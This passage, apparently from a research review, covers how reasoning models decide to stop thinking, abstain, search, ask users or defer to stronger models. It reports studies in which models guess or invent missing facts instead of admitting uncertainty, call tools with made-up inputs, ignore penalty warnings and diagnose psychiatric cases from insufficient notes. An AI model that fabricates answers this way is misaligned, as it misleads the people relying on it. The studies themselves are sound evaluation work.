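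Hay and colleagues prove that, on average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each one. In our example, the limit is 0.6/0.05 = 12 steps. If thinking could also replace a wrong answer with the right one, perfect information would be worth 1 and the limit would be 20. Either way, a plan to take a hundred steps on every question of this kind must be a mistake. But the limit applies only to the average. In one of their examples, the evidence can stay balanced for any number of steps, and the best policy keeps computing as long as it does.

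The limit doesn't help with missing facts, because certainty about the birthplace would be just as valuable as certainty about 220, even though thinking can't make the model certain of the birthplace.

#### Learning when to stop

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, trained a stopping rule that takes later steps into account. At the end of each paragraph of a model's thinking, the value of the position is

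*V* = max(*A*, E[*V*′ − *λ* × *n*])

*A* is the probability that the model would be right if it answered now, *V*′ is the value after the next paragraph, *n* is the number of tokens in that paragraph, and *λ* is the penalty per token. Since *V*′ is defined in the same way, the equation takes into account every later paragraph until the thinking ends. This is called a Bellman equation.

To get training data, the researchers had models solve problems from a collection of about 40,000. They interrupted each solution after every paragraph, forced the model to answer, and graded the result. They then trained a small add-on to stop the model's thinking at the points that best balanced accuracy and length. On mathematics problems, the add-on shortened the thinking by 20 to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

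They also prove that stopping whenever confidence passes a fixed threshold can be worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the confidence is exactly right and the threshold is the best one available. For example, suppose nine out of ten questions are like the birthplace question and one is like the counting problem in its original, one-step form. The model has a confidence of 0.6 in each, so with any fixed threshold it thinks about all of them or none. On average per question, thinking about all of them is worth −0.008, thinking about none is worth 0, and thinking only about the counting problems is worth 0.037.

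OS-Pruner has no option to abstain. When it stops, the model gives an answer, and a wrong answer carries no penalty beyond the tokens already used. The researchers also left out training problems that the model hadn't finished within 15,000 tokens, where knowing when to give up would probably be most useful.

### Whether the answer is likely to get better or worse

A forecast that the final answer will be right doesn't show whether to keep thinking, because the present answer may be better or worse than the final one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give the example of two attempts that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the model stopped now, it would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. It should stop in the first case and continue in the second. In general, they put the value of continuing at

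*Φ* − *π* − *λ* × E[*K*]

where *Φ* is the probability that the final answer will be right, *π* the probability that the present one is right, E[*K*] the expected amount of further computation, and *λ* its price per unit.

One experiment measured how often a model loses a right answer by continuing to think. It used 379 solutions in which a small DeepSeek model had reached the right answer within its first 2,048 tokens, and the model continued four times from each of these points. It ended with a wrong answer or none in 3.6% of the continuations, and a few problems accounted for most of these losses. From 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations ended with the right answer.

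They also inserted a false correction into the thinking at 90 of these points, telling the model that it had made an error and giving a wrong number as the answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep thinking, almost the same as without the false correction (94.4%). A rule based only on the quality of the current answer would have stopped the model when further thinking was most useful.

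If the model always has to answer, perfect stopping would improve its accuracy only slightly. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated the effect of a system that knew the right answers and stopped each attempt at the best moment. Accuracy would rise from 77.3% to 79.1% for the small model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a larger one, with 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical stopping rules they tried both saved tokens and improved accuracy.

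These results also cast doubt on some reports that long thinking makes answers worse. Accuracy among the small model's unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because attempts on easier problems tended to finish early and drop out of the comparison. Their loss lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while the attempts still running improved by 8.5 points. However, the tests covered only fairly small models, mostly with short limits on thinking, so much longer thinking could still make answers worse.

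### Abstaining partway through

Stopping is more useful if the model can abstain instead of giving a bad answer. Davidov and colleagues study a system that can abstain after any token. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns *r*, the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

This is the scoring from our example on a different scale. If we subtract *r* from every score and divide by 1 − *r*, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*r*/(1 − *r*). So *r* is the break-even confidence, and an *r* of 0.75 corresponds to losing 3 points for a wrong answer. But this scoring doesn't penalize token use, so any computation that the system saves is a benefit the score doesn't count.

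Let *V* be the probability that the model's final answer will be right if it continues without ever abstaining. Under Davidov and colleagues' rule, the model abstains as soon as *V* falls below *r*.

#### What the proofs establish

Assuming that the system knows *V* exactly, Davidov and colleagues prove that:

- The rule never does worse on average than always answering, and it does better if *V* ever falls below *r*.
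- It does at least as well as comparing *V* with *r* once, before the model writes anything.
- It does at least as well as making that comparison once at some later token, provided that an attempt whose *V* has fallen below *r* can't have recovered by then.
- It is the best possible rule if the underlying model is itself optimal.

The researchers also limit how much the rule can gain over always answering. If *V* never changes by more than *L* from one token to the next, the gain is at most

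*α*₁ × *r* + (*α* − *α*₁) × *L*

Here *α* is the share of questions on which the system abstains, and *α*₁ is the share on which it abstains before the model writes anything. If *V* first falls below *r* after the model has started writing, it was at least *r* one token earlier, so it is now at most *L* below *r*. If *r* is 0.75, *L* is 0.05, and the system abstains on 40% of questions, a quarter of them before the model writes anything, the gain is at most 0.09.

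The optimality result applies less to real models than it seems to. The proof defines an optimal model as one that no change to its output could improve, so it gives a right answer whenever one exists. It would name the right village when asked about the schoolteacher. It would need to abstain only if no answer could count as right.

The condition about recovery matters more. If a single check at token *k* comes later than the rule's decision to abstain, some of the abandoned attempts might have recovered by then. Davidov and colleagues call the resulting loss the expected recovery surplus:

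E[**1**(*τ* < *k*) × max(0, *V*ₖ₋₁ − *r*)]

Here *τ* is the token at which the rule abstains, **1**(*τ* < *k*) equals 1 if the rule abstains before token *k* and 0 otherwise, and *V*ₖ₋₁ is the value just before the later check. The surplus is the average amount by which abandoned attempts would have exceeded *r*.

The counting problem shows how large this loss can be. Its *V* is 0.6, which is below 0.75, so under the rule the system abstains immediately and scores 0.75, even though the model should think. If the system waited until the model had checked its work, it would let the model answer when *V* was 0.96 and abstain when *V* was 0.24, for an average score of (0.96 + 0.75)/2 = 0.855. The recovery surplus is the difference, 0.105. Dividing by 0.25 converts this to our original scale and gives 0.42, the same value we found for thinking before subtracting its cost.

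The simpler rule goes wrong because *V* is calculated as if the model will answer no matter what it finds. A system that can still abstain later keeps the benefit when thinking goes well and avoids most of the harm when it goes badly. Davidov and colleagues derive a condition that accounts for this. Under that condition, the best system abstains only if continuing, with the option of abstaining later, is worth less than *r*. They argue in an appendix that the simpler rule meets the condition, but the counting problem is a counterexample.

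#### Estimating the chance of success

*V* isn't available in a real system, so Davidov and colleagues estimate it at each token with a probe on the model's activations. They collected complete solutions, labelled every token of a solution with 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if wrong, and trained the probe to predict the label. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the probe's output at each token is the probability that the final answer will be right.

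They tested the rule on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini, using GSM8K and OlympiadBench, whose competition problems are much harder. They compared it with probes and other methods that decided only once, either before the model wrote anything or after a fixed number of tokens (20 for GSM8K and 100 for OlympiadBench). The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench when each method abstained on 90% of the problems.

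| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best method using only the question | Best method using a fixed number of tokens | Rule applied at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

If a wrong answer loses 3 points and Qwen answers only ten of 100 problems, its expected score would be zero at 75% accuracy and 6.4 at 91%. Answering all 100 would score −128, though Qwen would solve 43 problems instead of about nine.

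On GSM8K, where the models got 87 to 88% right without abstaining, the rule raised accuracy on the problems they answered to 92% when it abstained on a tenth of the problems and to 99% when it abstained on nine tenths. A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, so it had probably learned more than features specific to GSM8K. The method also worked for avoiding toxic text. When it abstained on 30% of prompts, none of the remaining responses were toxic, while the best alternative had to abstain on 60% to do the same.

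The rule has an advantage in these comparisons because it can use everything the model writes, while the alternatives use at most the first 100 tokens. Davidov and colleagues didn't compare it with a method that waits for the finished answer and then decides whether to show it. Such a method would have at least as much information, so the results don't show that abstaining early makes the remaining answers more accurate than abstaining at the end. Abstaining early more clearly saves tokens. On average, the system abstained in the first half of the solution, and it saved 63 to 95% as many tokens as a probe that decided before the model wrote anything.

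#### Setting the abstention reward

A higher abstention reward *r* makes the system abstain more often, which generally saves tokens and raises selective accuracy but produces fewer right answers. Davidov and colleagues agree that a higher reward saves more computation, but they write that a lower one gives higher selective accuracy. Their results contradict this, since selective accuracy rose with the abstention rate in their experiments.

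Setting *r* is also harder than the theory suggests. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, *r* should be 0.75, but the probe's estimates are not perfectly calibrated. In the main experiments, the researchers instead chose the threshold that produced a given abstention rate on a separate set of problems. The abstention rate on new problems was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This method only requires the probe to rank attempts correctly, but the user still has to work out which abstention rate suits the penalty for a mistake.

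#### What a larger budget would change

*V* is the chance that the model succeeds within its present token limit, so with a limit of fifty tokens, the model should abstain under this rule on both the ten-digit multiplication and the schoolteacher's birthday. A system that could raise the limit would also need to estimate the chance of success under the higher limit. A probe trained only on solutions that the model wrote under the old limit has no examples of what the model could do with more tokens.

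## When to turn to search, code or another model

When more thinking isn't worthwhile, a model may be able to search the web, run a program, ask the user a question or pass the problem to another model instead of giving a doubtful answer or none. Each of these options helps with only some kinds of failure.

### Matching the tool to the failure

A model that lacks a fact should search for it. If a web page gives the schoolteacher's birthday, the model can answer easily once it finds that page. Search can also help a model recall a fact it has learned, even if the results don't contain the answer. Gekhman and colleagues' model named the tenth king of Nepal when the prompt listed the first nine, and a search could supply a list like that.

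Search does little to fix a miscalculation. Probably no web page gives the product of 4,827,193,056 and 7,310,562,948, so a search would return pages about other numbers or about how to multiply, which the model has already learned. A short program can compute the exact product almost instantly, but it can't supply the missing birthday.

The train question leaves out the distance, which only the user can supply, so the model should ask how far the train is going. A search would find timetables for other trains. If the model made up a distance and ran a program, the program would return a precise arrival time for a trip the user hadn't described.

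A stronger model may help with facts or calculations, since it has usually stored more facts and makes fewer mistakes. A model that thinks for longer helps more with calculations than with facts. Some questions need two tools in order, such as a search for the schoolteacher's date of birth and then a program to work out the weekday.

The right tool can still fail if the model can't operate it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a calculator for word problems with large numbers. When the model chose whether to use the calculator, it did so on 97% of the problems and solved 2%. With calculator use capped at 20% of the problems, it solved 14%.

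### When a search is worth its cost

Take the question about the schoolteacher's birthplace again, with the same scoring (1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining). At a confidence of 0.6, abstaining was better than answering or thinking longer. Now suppose a search finds a page with the right answer with probability *f*, finds a misleading page that the model believes with probability *m*, and costs *c* points. If it finds nothing, the model abstains. The search is then worth

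*f* − 3*m* − *c*

With *f* = 0.7, *m* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1, that comes to 0.3, which is better than thinking or abstaining. With *f* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.2, it comes to −0.1, and the model should abstain. The search finds a page 80% of the time in both cases, but in the second case only three in four of those pages are right. That equals the break-even confidence of 0.75, so the expected score is zero before subtracting *c* for the search.

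A second search can be a worthwhile check on the first. Suppose the model runs one whenever the first search finds a page, and the second search exposes half of the misleading pages without casting doubt on any correct ones. With the first set of numbers, the second search adds 0.08 to the average loss and removes 0.15.

Searching can also lower the expected score. If the model has a 0.95 probability of being right about the birthplace, answering immediately scores 0.80 on average. If it searches first, uses whatever answer it finds and relies on memory only when it finds nothing, the expected score falls to 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.80 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.46.

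### How well models choose for themselves

Before 2025, much of the research on this question was about adaptive retrieval, in which a system looks up documents only when the model seems to need them. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes early methods that used simple rules or classifiers to detect uncertainty, and later ones that read the model's internal states. *Toolformer* (Schick and colleagues, 2023) and *Self-RAG* (Asai and colleagues, 2024) trained models to make the decision themselves. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong and colleagues, 2024) based the decision on how complex the question was.

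Uncertainty is a reasonable trigger for searching if search is the only tool and missing facts are the only problem. It is less useful when the model could also have miscalculated, or when the search might find nothing.

Wu, Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model needs help from whether a particular tool would improve its answer. In one test, seven models described 500 people and things that users had mentioned in real chats. An AI grader scored how factual each description was, from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for five of the models, and the brackets show the share of questions for which each model used search.

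| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

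Llama searched for every question and Mistral for none, so neither model's use of search depended on the question. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the questions, with no benefit. The hindsight column probably overstates what better choices could achieve, because picking the better of two answers also exploits chance differences between them. This matters most for GPT-5.5, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.

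Searching helped mainly where the models did badly without it. It improved 44% of the GPT-OSS-120B answers that had low or middling scores without search, and made 32% of the high-scoring ones worse.

Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it needed help. When the classifier decided whether to search, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72% of the questions and scored 0.76, the same as when it always searched. But on the word problems with large numbers, the classifier made Mistral use the calculator more and lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether a tool would help was much harder than predicting whether the model needed help, because the tool's benefit depends on what it returns and what the model does with the result.

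### Unnecessary and omitted searches

*Search Wisely* (2025) gives the usual definitions of unnecessary and omitted searches. A search is unnecessary if the model could have got the same result from its weights and its earlier steps. A model has omitted a search if it takes a step without searching and gets it wrong. To detect unnecessary searches, the researchers cut off the model's text just before each search, had it answer from memory and checked whether the answer was the same.

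Both definitions have problems. If the model has a confidence of 0.6 in the teacher's birthplace, searching is a good decision, but the search counts as unnecessary when the model's guess was right. A miscalculation also counts as an omitted search, even though searching wouldn't have fixed it.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found lower accuracy when models omitted searches, repeated the same query or wrote invalid queries. Some of the difference may be because models repeat queries more often on hard questions.

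### Training models to use tools when they help

If training rewards only right answers, nothing discourages unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) reports that searching then becomes the default, and that a fixed penalty doesn't reliably correct this because the model keeps changing during training. A bonus for using tools can increase harmful calls as well as helpful ones. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), adding 0.1 to the reward for right answers that used an image-zooming tool led one model to make more of both.

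Tasks sometimes need more tool calls. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to arithmetic puzzles. Tool calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose too.

Researchers have tried several more selective training signals.

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models on worked solutions that mix steps done from memory with steps that use a search engine, run code or ask the user. Each step includes a reason for using or not using a tool.

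**Preferences between kinds of reply.** In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) trained models to prefer the right kind of reply to a wrong one. The models could call a tool, ask for missing information, say that the available tools can't answer the question, or answer directly.

**A bonus for well-judged steps.** In *HiPRAG*, a right answer in the required format earns

1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps)

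A step is good if it is neither an unnecessary search nor an error made without searching. A model gets no bonus for a wrong answer, even if it reached that answer efficiently.

**A price for each call.** An earlier method called OTC-PO compares a model's calls with those in its own shortest successful attempt. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, instead estimate before training how many calls each task needs. A right answer earns

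1 + 0.5 × tanh(*γ*(1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the number of calls divided by the estimate, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the model failed to find. Repeated calls count twice. The function tanh keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5, and *γ* sets how steeply it falls as calls increase. If a task needs four calls, *γ* is 1 and the model finds all the evidence without repeating a call, a right answer earns 1.23 after two calls, 1 after four and 0.62 after eight. A correct guess with no calls also earns only 1, because the model found none of the evidence. Users can choose low or high effort, which changes *γ*.

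*LightSearcher* (2025) takes yet another approach and penalizes extra calls only on questions that the model can answer unaided.

The table compares results before and after training, or with a similar model that lacked the new signal.

| Study and model | Task | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Competition mathematics | 51.0% → 54.8% | 1.93 → 0.88 |
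| Qian and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Changing facts | 56% → 67% | 2.05 → 1.05 |
| Ross and colleagues, 8B model | Choosing the kind of reply | 49.1% → 70.0% | not reported |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | Factual questions | 59.3% → 64.1% | 2.45 → 1.75 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B, low effort | Long research tasks | 40.2% → 39.8% | 8.26 → 3.42 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B, high effort | Long research tasks | 40.2% → 43.8% | 8.26 → 4.44 |
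| OTC-PO as rebuilt by Ye and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B | Long research tasks | 40.2% → 40.6% | 8.26 → 5.01 |

The drop in tool calls is more impressive than most of the gains in accuracy. Before training, Qian and colleagues' Llama model scored 53.0% in mathematics without tools and slightly less with them. Their method lowered a 24-billion-weight Mistral model's mathematics score from 76.0% to 69.8%.

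Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that 2.3% of searches were unnecessary with their method, compared with over 27% in earlier work. The same model trained without the bonus is a fairer comparison, and only 5.2% of its searches were unnecessary. Their experiments with the 3B model also show why a reward should cover both unnecessary and omitted searches. When the bonus covered only unnecessary searches, accuracy was 58.8%, slightly below the figure with no bonus, and the share of steps without a search that were wrong rose from 47.5% to 52.7%. When it covered only omitted searches, accuracy was 63.3%.

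Ye and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a 27-billion-weight model with OTC-PO. After 300 training steps, the model almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. Their own method avoided this. More than half of the calls it cut at low effort came from attempts that had previously used all 20 permitted calls, and nearly all of those attempts had ended in wrong answers. But about a fifth of the calls it cut had been necessary. On one set of simpler questions, the 9-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort.

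### Asking the user

A clarifying question takes up the user's time, but it is the only good choice when the user alone knows the missing condition.

Qian and colleagues tested this with vague requests that each left out two to four details. After training, Llama 3.1 8B still asked about 3.8 questions per request, but it recovered 81% of the missing details in one category and 67% in another, up from 55% and 26%. GPT-4o, without this training, asked 1.2 questions per request and recovered 41% and 16%. Models can also ask about the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to find the next music festival in their city, and the model asks what music they like instead of where they live.

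Ross and colleagues tested models on requests where a suitable tool was available but the user had left out information it required. Several models asked for the missing information more than half of the time, but they still often made it up and called the tool. Training only on examples of the right reply made models use tools too rarely, and training on preferences largely avoided this. Every question in the test required a tool, so the results don't show whether the models would make unnecessary calls on questions they could answer themselves.

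### Whether to search again

After a search, the model has to decide whether it has found enough. *MetaRAG* (2026) describes a model that found pages identifying Toby Kebbell as an actor in both *Dead Man's Shoes* and *Kong: Skull Island*, but kept searching, switched to Tom Hiddleston and gave a wrong answer. Stopping too soon may be the more common problem on long research tasks, though. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), for five of six systems, most errors came from never finding the evidence rather than misusing it. The main cause was poor queries.

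*Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for this decision. After two rounds of tool use, it chooses whether the model should answer or continue for up to four more rounds. The controller simulates how the model's work might continue, but only when it predicts that the simulation will be quick. Otherwise it uses a simpler rule based on the text so far. The table shows the results on 71 questions that require several facts. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

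| Rule | F1 | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.434 | 561 |
| Always continue | 0.534 | 1,410 |
| Simpler rule | 0.519 | 1,369 |
| Controller with simulations | 0.519 | 1,372 |

The simulations added computation without improving the answers, and always continuing gave the highest F1 and used only about 3% more tokens. In a separate test on 65 questions, a related controller did somewhat better, with an F1 of 0.565 and 110 tool calls, compared with 0.542 and 134 when the model could always continue. A controller that used only the text reached the same F1 as the related controller with about 6% more calls but fewer tokens.

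### Passing the question to a slower or stronger model

Deferral means passing a question to a person, a slower reasoner or a stronger model. In a cascade, a smaller model tries each question first and passes it to a stronger one when its confidence is low. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) describes an earlier system, ReDAct, in which a small model matched a large one on two sets of simulated tasks by deferring about 15% of its decisions.

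Bailo tested deferral in the shooting game Doom. Fast models chose a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, in a single forward pass. A slower model, Qwen3.6, could reason before choosing. Bailo counted a choice as right if it matched that of a rule-based program.

On 600 saved game situations, a fast model called Laya was right 56% of the time and a slower model 69%. When Laya passed the slower model the 30% of decisions in which its own confidence was lowest, their combined accuracy was 75%. Passing on a random 30% would have given about 60%.

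The 15-point gain depended on how well Laya's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones (AUROC 0.89). Kev 9B was more accurate than Laya (60%), but its AUROC was only 0.61, and deferring its least confident decisions was no better than deferring at random. Across nine fast models, each tested with the options in two orders, AUROC and the gain from deferral had a rank correlation of 0.87.

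Laya's confidence mostly reflected the kind of situation. It was high for fights, where Laya was nearly always right, and low for decisions about when to leave, where Laya was always wrong. Within each kind of situation, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying mistakes. Telling the kinds of situation apart was enough here, but it would help much less if mistakes were spread evenly across them.

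The 75% is also somewhat inflated, because Bailo picked the model and the deferral rate using the same questions he used to measure accuracy. When he chose them on some games and tested them on others, the gain over random deferral was 13 points, or 8 with the options shuffled. With shuffled options, the combination was about 5 points less accurate than the slow model alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

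The game required a decision every half second, but the slow model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, so deferring 30% of decisions to it was impossible in real time. In live games, Bailo let one plan from the slow model guide several decisions. In the main versions, a plan was typically based on a view of the game that was 9 to 29 seconds old by the time the plan took effect. The player did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games. A fixed rule to explore covered as much of the map as the slow model's plans, but the player died more often under that rule.

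In some of the live failures, the model reasoned about a missing fact that it could have learned by acting. The game didn't show whether a closed door was locked. In 17 of the 25 cases where a door blocked its plan, the model concluded that it needed a key. It tried opening the door only once.

A cascade could also save computation by abstaining before it consults the larger model. Suppose a small model has 5% confidence in its answers to both the ten-digit multiplication and the schoolteacher's birthday, and consulting a larger model deducts 0.1 points. The larger model would get the multiplication right 90% of the time, for an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. It would abstain on the birthday, so consulting it would lose 0.1 points. If the two kinds of question are equally common, sending both to the larger model scores 0.2 per question on average, while sending only the multiplication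 scores 0.25.

To do this, the small model would have to predict the larger model's success as well as its own. Abstaining on a multiplication the larger model could solve loses 0.5 points, while sending the larger model a birthday question it can't answer loses only 0.1. If the small model can't tell which kind of question it has, it should abstain only when the chance that the larger model can help is below one in six.

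## What training teaches models about persisting and saying "I don't know"

Rules for when to answer, think longer or abstain are useful only if models follow them, and training can teach habits that conflict with them. Developers usually train thinking models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, a right final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. (Benchmarks that count only right answers have the same flaw.)

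### Why guessing and persistence pay

A wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Training rewards persistence for a similar reason. If another 10,000 tokens of thinking raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%, they double the expected reward. The extra tokens don't reduce the reward unless the developer penalizes length or the model hits its token limit.

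With a common training method called GRPO, abstention does even worse. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose eight attempts consist of one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. If all the attempts fail, they all get an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. So this reward sometimes discourages abstention and never encourages it.

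Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether a warning could undo the habit of guessing. They told 11 leading models that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and on grade-school mathematics the size of the penalty made almost no difference. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 if it always abstained.

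Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override a habit learned in training. But overconfidence could produce the same result, because a model that is 99.9% sure of every answer should answer even when a mistake loses 100 points.

### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models abstain on flawed questions. The researchers tested 20 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types. The examples in the table are invented.

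| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life outside the solar system? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Answer may have changed since training | Who is the current world chess champion? |
| Subjective | What is the best Beatles album? |
| Missing context | When does the train arrive, if nobody says how far it has to go? |
| Unclear intent | How big is Georgia? (the country or the US state) |

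Not all of these questions are unanswerable in the sense used here. A model could find the answer to the chess question with a web search.

The models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset but almost none in another, a set of medical cases. Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones. To measure the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two thinking models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models their developers had started from. The thinking models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they gave more right answers.

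This comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because both thinking models learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct output. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply during an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that few of those examples had missing context.

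They also varied the thinking budget of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the budget grew, accuracy rose, but abstention did not improve on one set of flawed math problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The thinking often included statements of uncertainty that were missing from the final answer.

A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals. It described flaws that a model can look for in the question, while the penalty warnings, which failed, required the model to judge its own chances on a sound question. It may be easier to prompt a model to recognize that a question has no answer than to recognize that a question is hard for it. However, *AbstentionBench* can't show whether a model has identified the flaw, because a bare "I don't know" counts as a success.

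### Thinking budgets and psychiatric diagnosis

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,048 case notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists judged that about 9% of the notes contained too little information for a diagnosis. In one version of the test, models saw each note in up to five parts. After each part, they could diagnose, ask for specific information or abstain.

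Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a diagnosis in 24.2% of the cases that had too little information. The rate was 18.9% with a budget of 128 thinking tokens and 23.2% with 2,048. These percentages match 23, 18 and 22 cases out of 95, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

More importantly, the model's abstentions depended little on whether it had enough information. With 2,048 tokens, it abstained on 76.8% of the cases with too little information and on 71.4% of those with enough. An "I can't tell" from this model would therefore give a doctor almost no information about whether the notes were sufficient.

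Other models made the opposite mistake. Given the whole note and a reminder that it could abstain, GPT-5.4 still diagnosed about 70% of the insufficient cases and abstained on 14% of the sufficient ones. Mistral 3.1 diagnosed 24% of the insufficient cases and abstained on 58% of the sufficient ones. Models also rarely asked for missing information unless told to. At the first stage, GPT-5.4 did so in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it.

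### Models that notice a flaw and carry on

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues use a problem in which the model must calculate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of ⊗. In one failed reply, the model treats ⊗ as addition and answers 0.

The researchers gave five open thinking models 1,000 mathematics problems with flaws like this and told the models to say "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models did so on 18 to 52% of the problems. They made something up and answered on 17 to 29%. The more common failure in all five models was to still be thinking at the 10,000-token limit, which happened on 31 to 54% of the problems.

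The models often appeared to have detected the flaw. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the unfinished attempts and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in 53 to 85% of these attempts. The models could also usually explain what was wrong, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had just told them that the question was unanswerable.

Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on the models' activations to detect flawed problems. When the probe detects one, the system inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information is missing. The table shows the results on a separate set of 284 flawed and 284 sound problems.

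| Model | Abstained on flawed problems | Solved sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The method causes little needless abstention, but it is designed for questions that have no answer, not for sound problems that are too hard. The models sometimes abstained for the wrong reason. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 73.9% of the flawed problems but correctly explained the flaw in only 61.9%. Stopping the thinking early without the instruction made this model invent answers more often (35.2%, up from 25.0%), so cutting off useless thinking isn't enough by itself.

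#### Thinking when told not to

Models also reason when told not to. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned off the thinking mode of six models, or set it to the minimum, and checked whether the visible reply still contained a step of reasoning before the answer. They then added an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning.

| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, thinking off | With the added instruction |
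|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the instruction reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers made four of the models begin with an answer by writing the opening words of the reply, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Much of the "inertia" is therefore useful thinking, and a score with "thinking off" may include a good deal of it, especially in mathematics. Because the problems all had answers, these results don't show whether models would persist with an unanswerable one.

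### Rewards that teach models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward so that a wrong answer loses *W* points and "I don't know" earns 0, which puts the break-even confidence at *W*/(1 + *W*). They trained a small Qwen3 model on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

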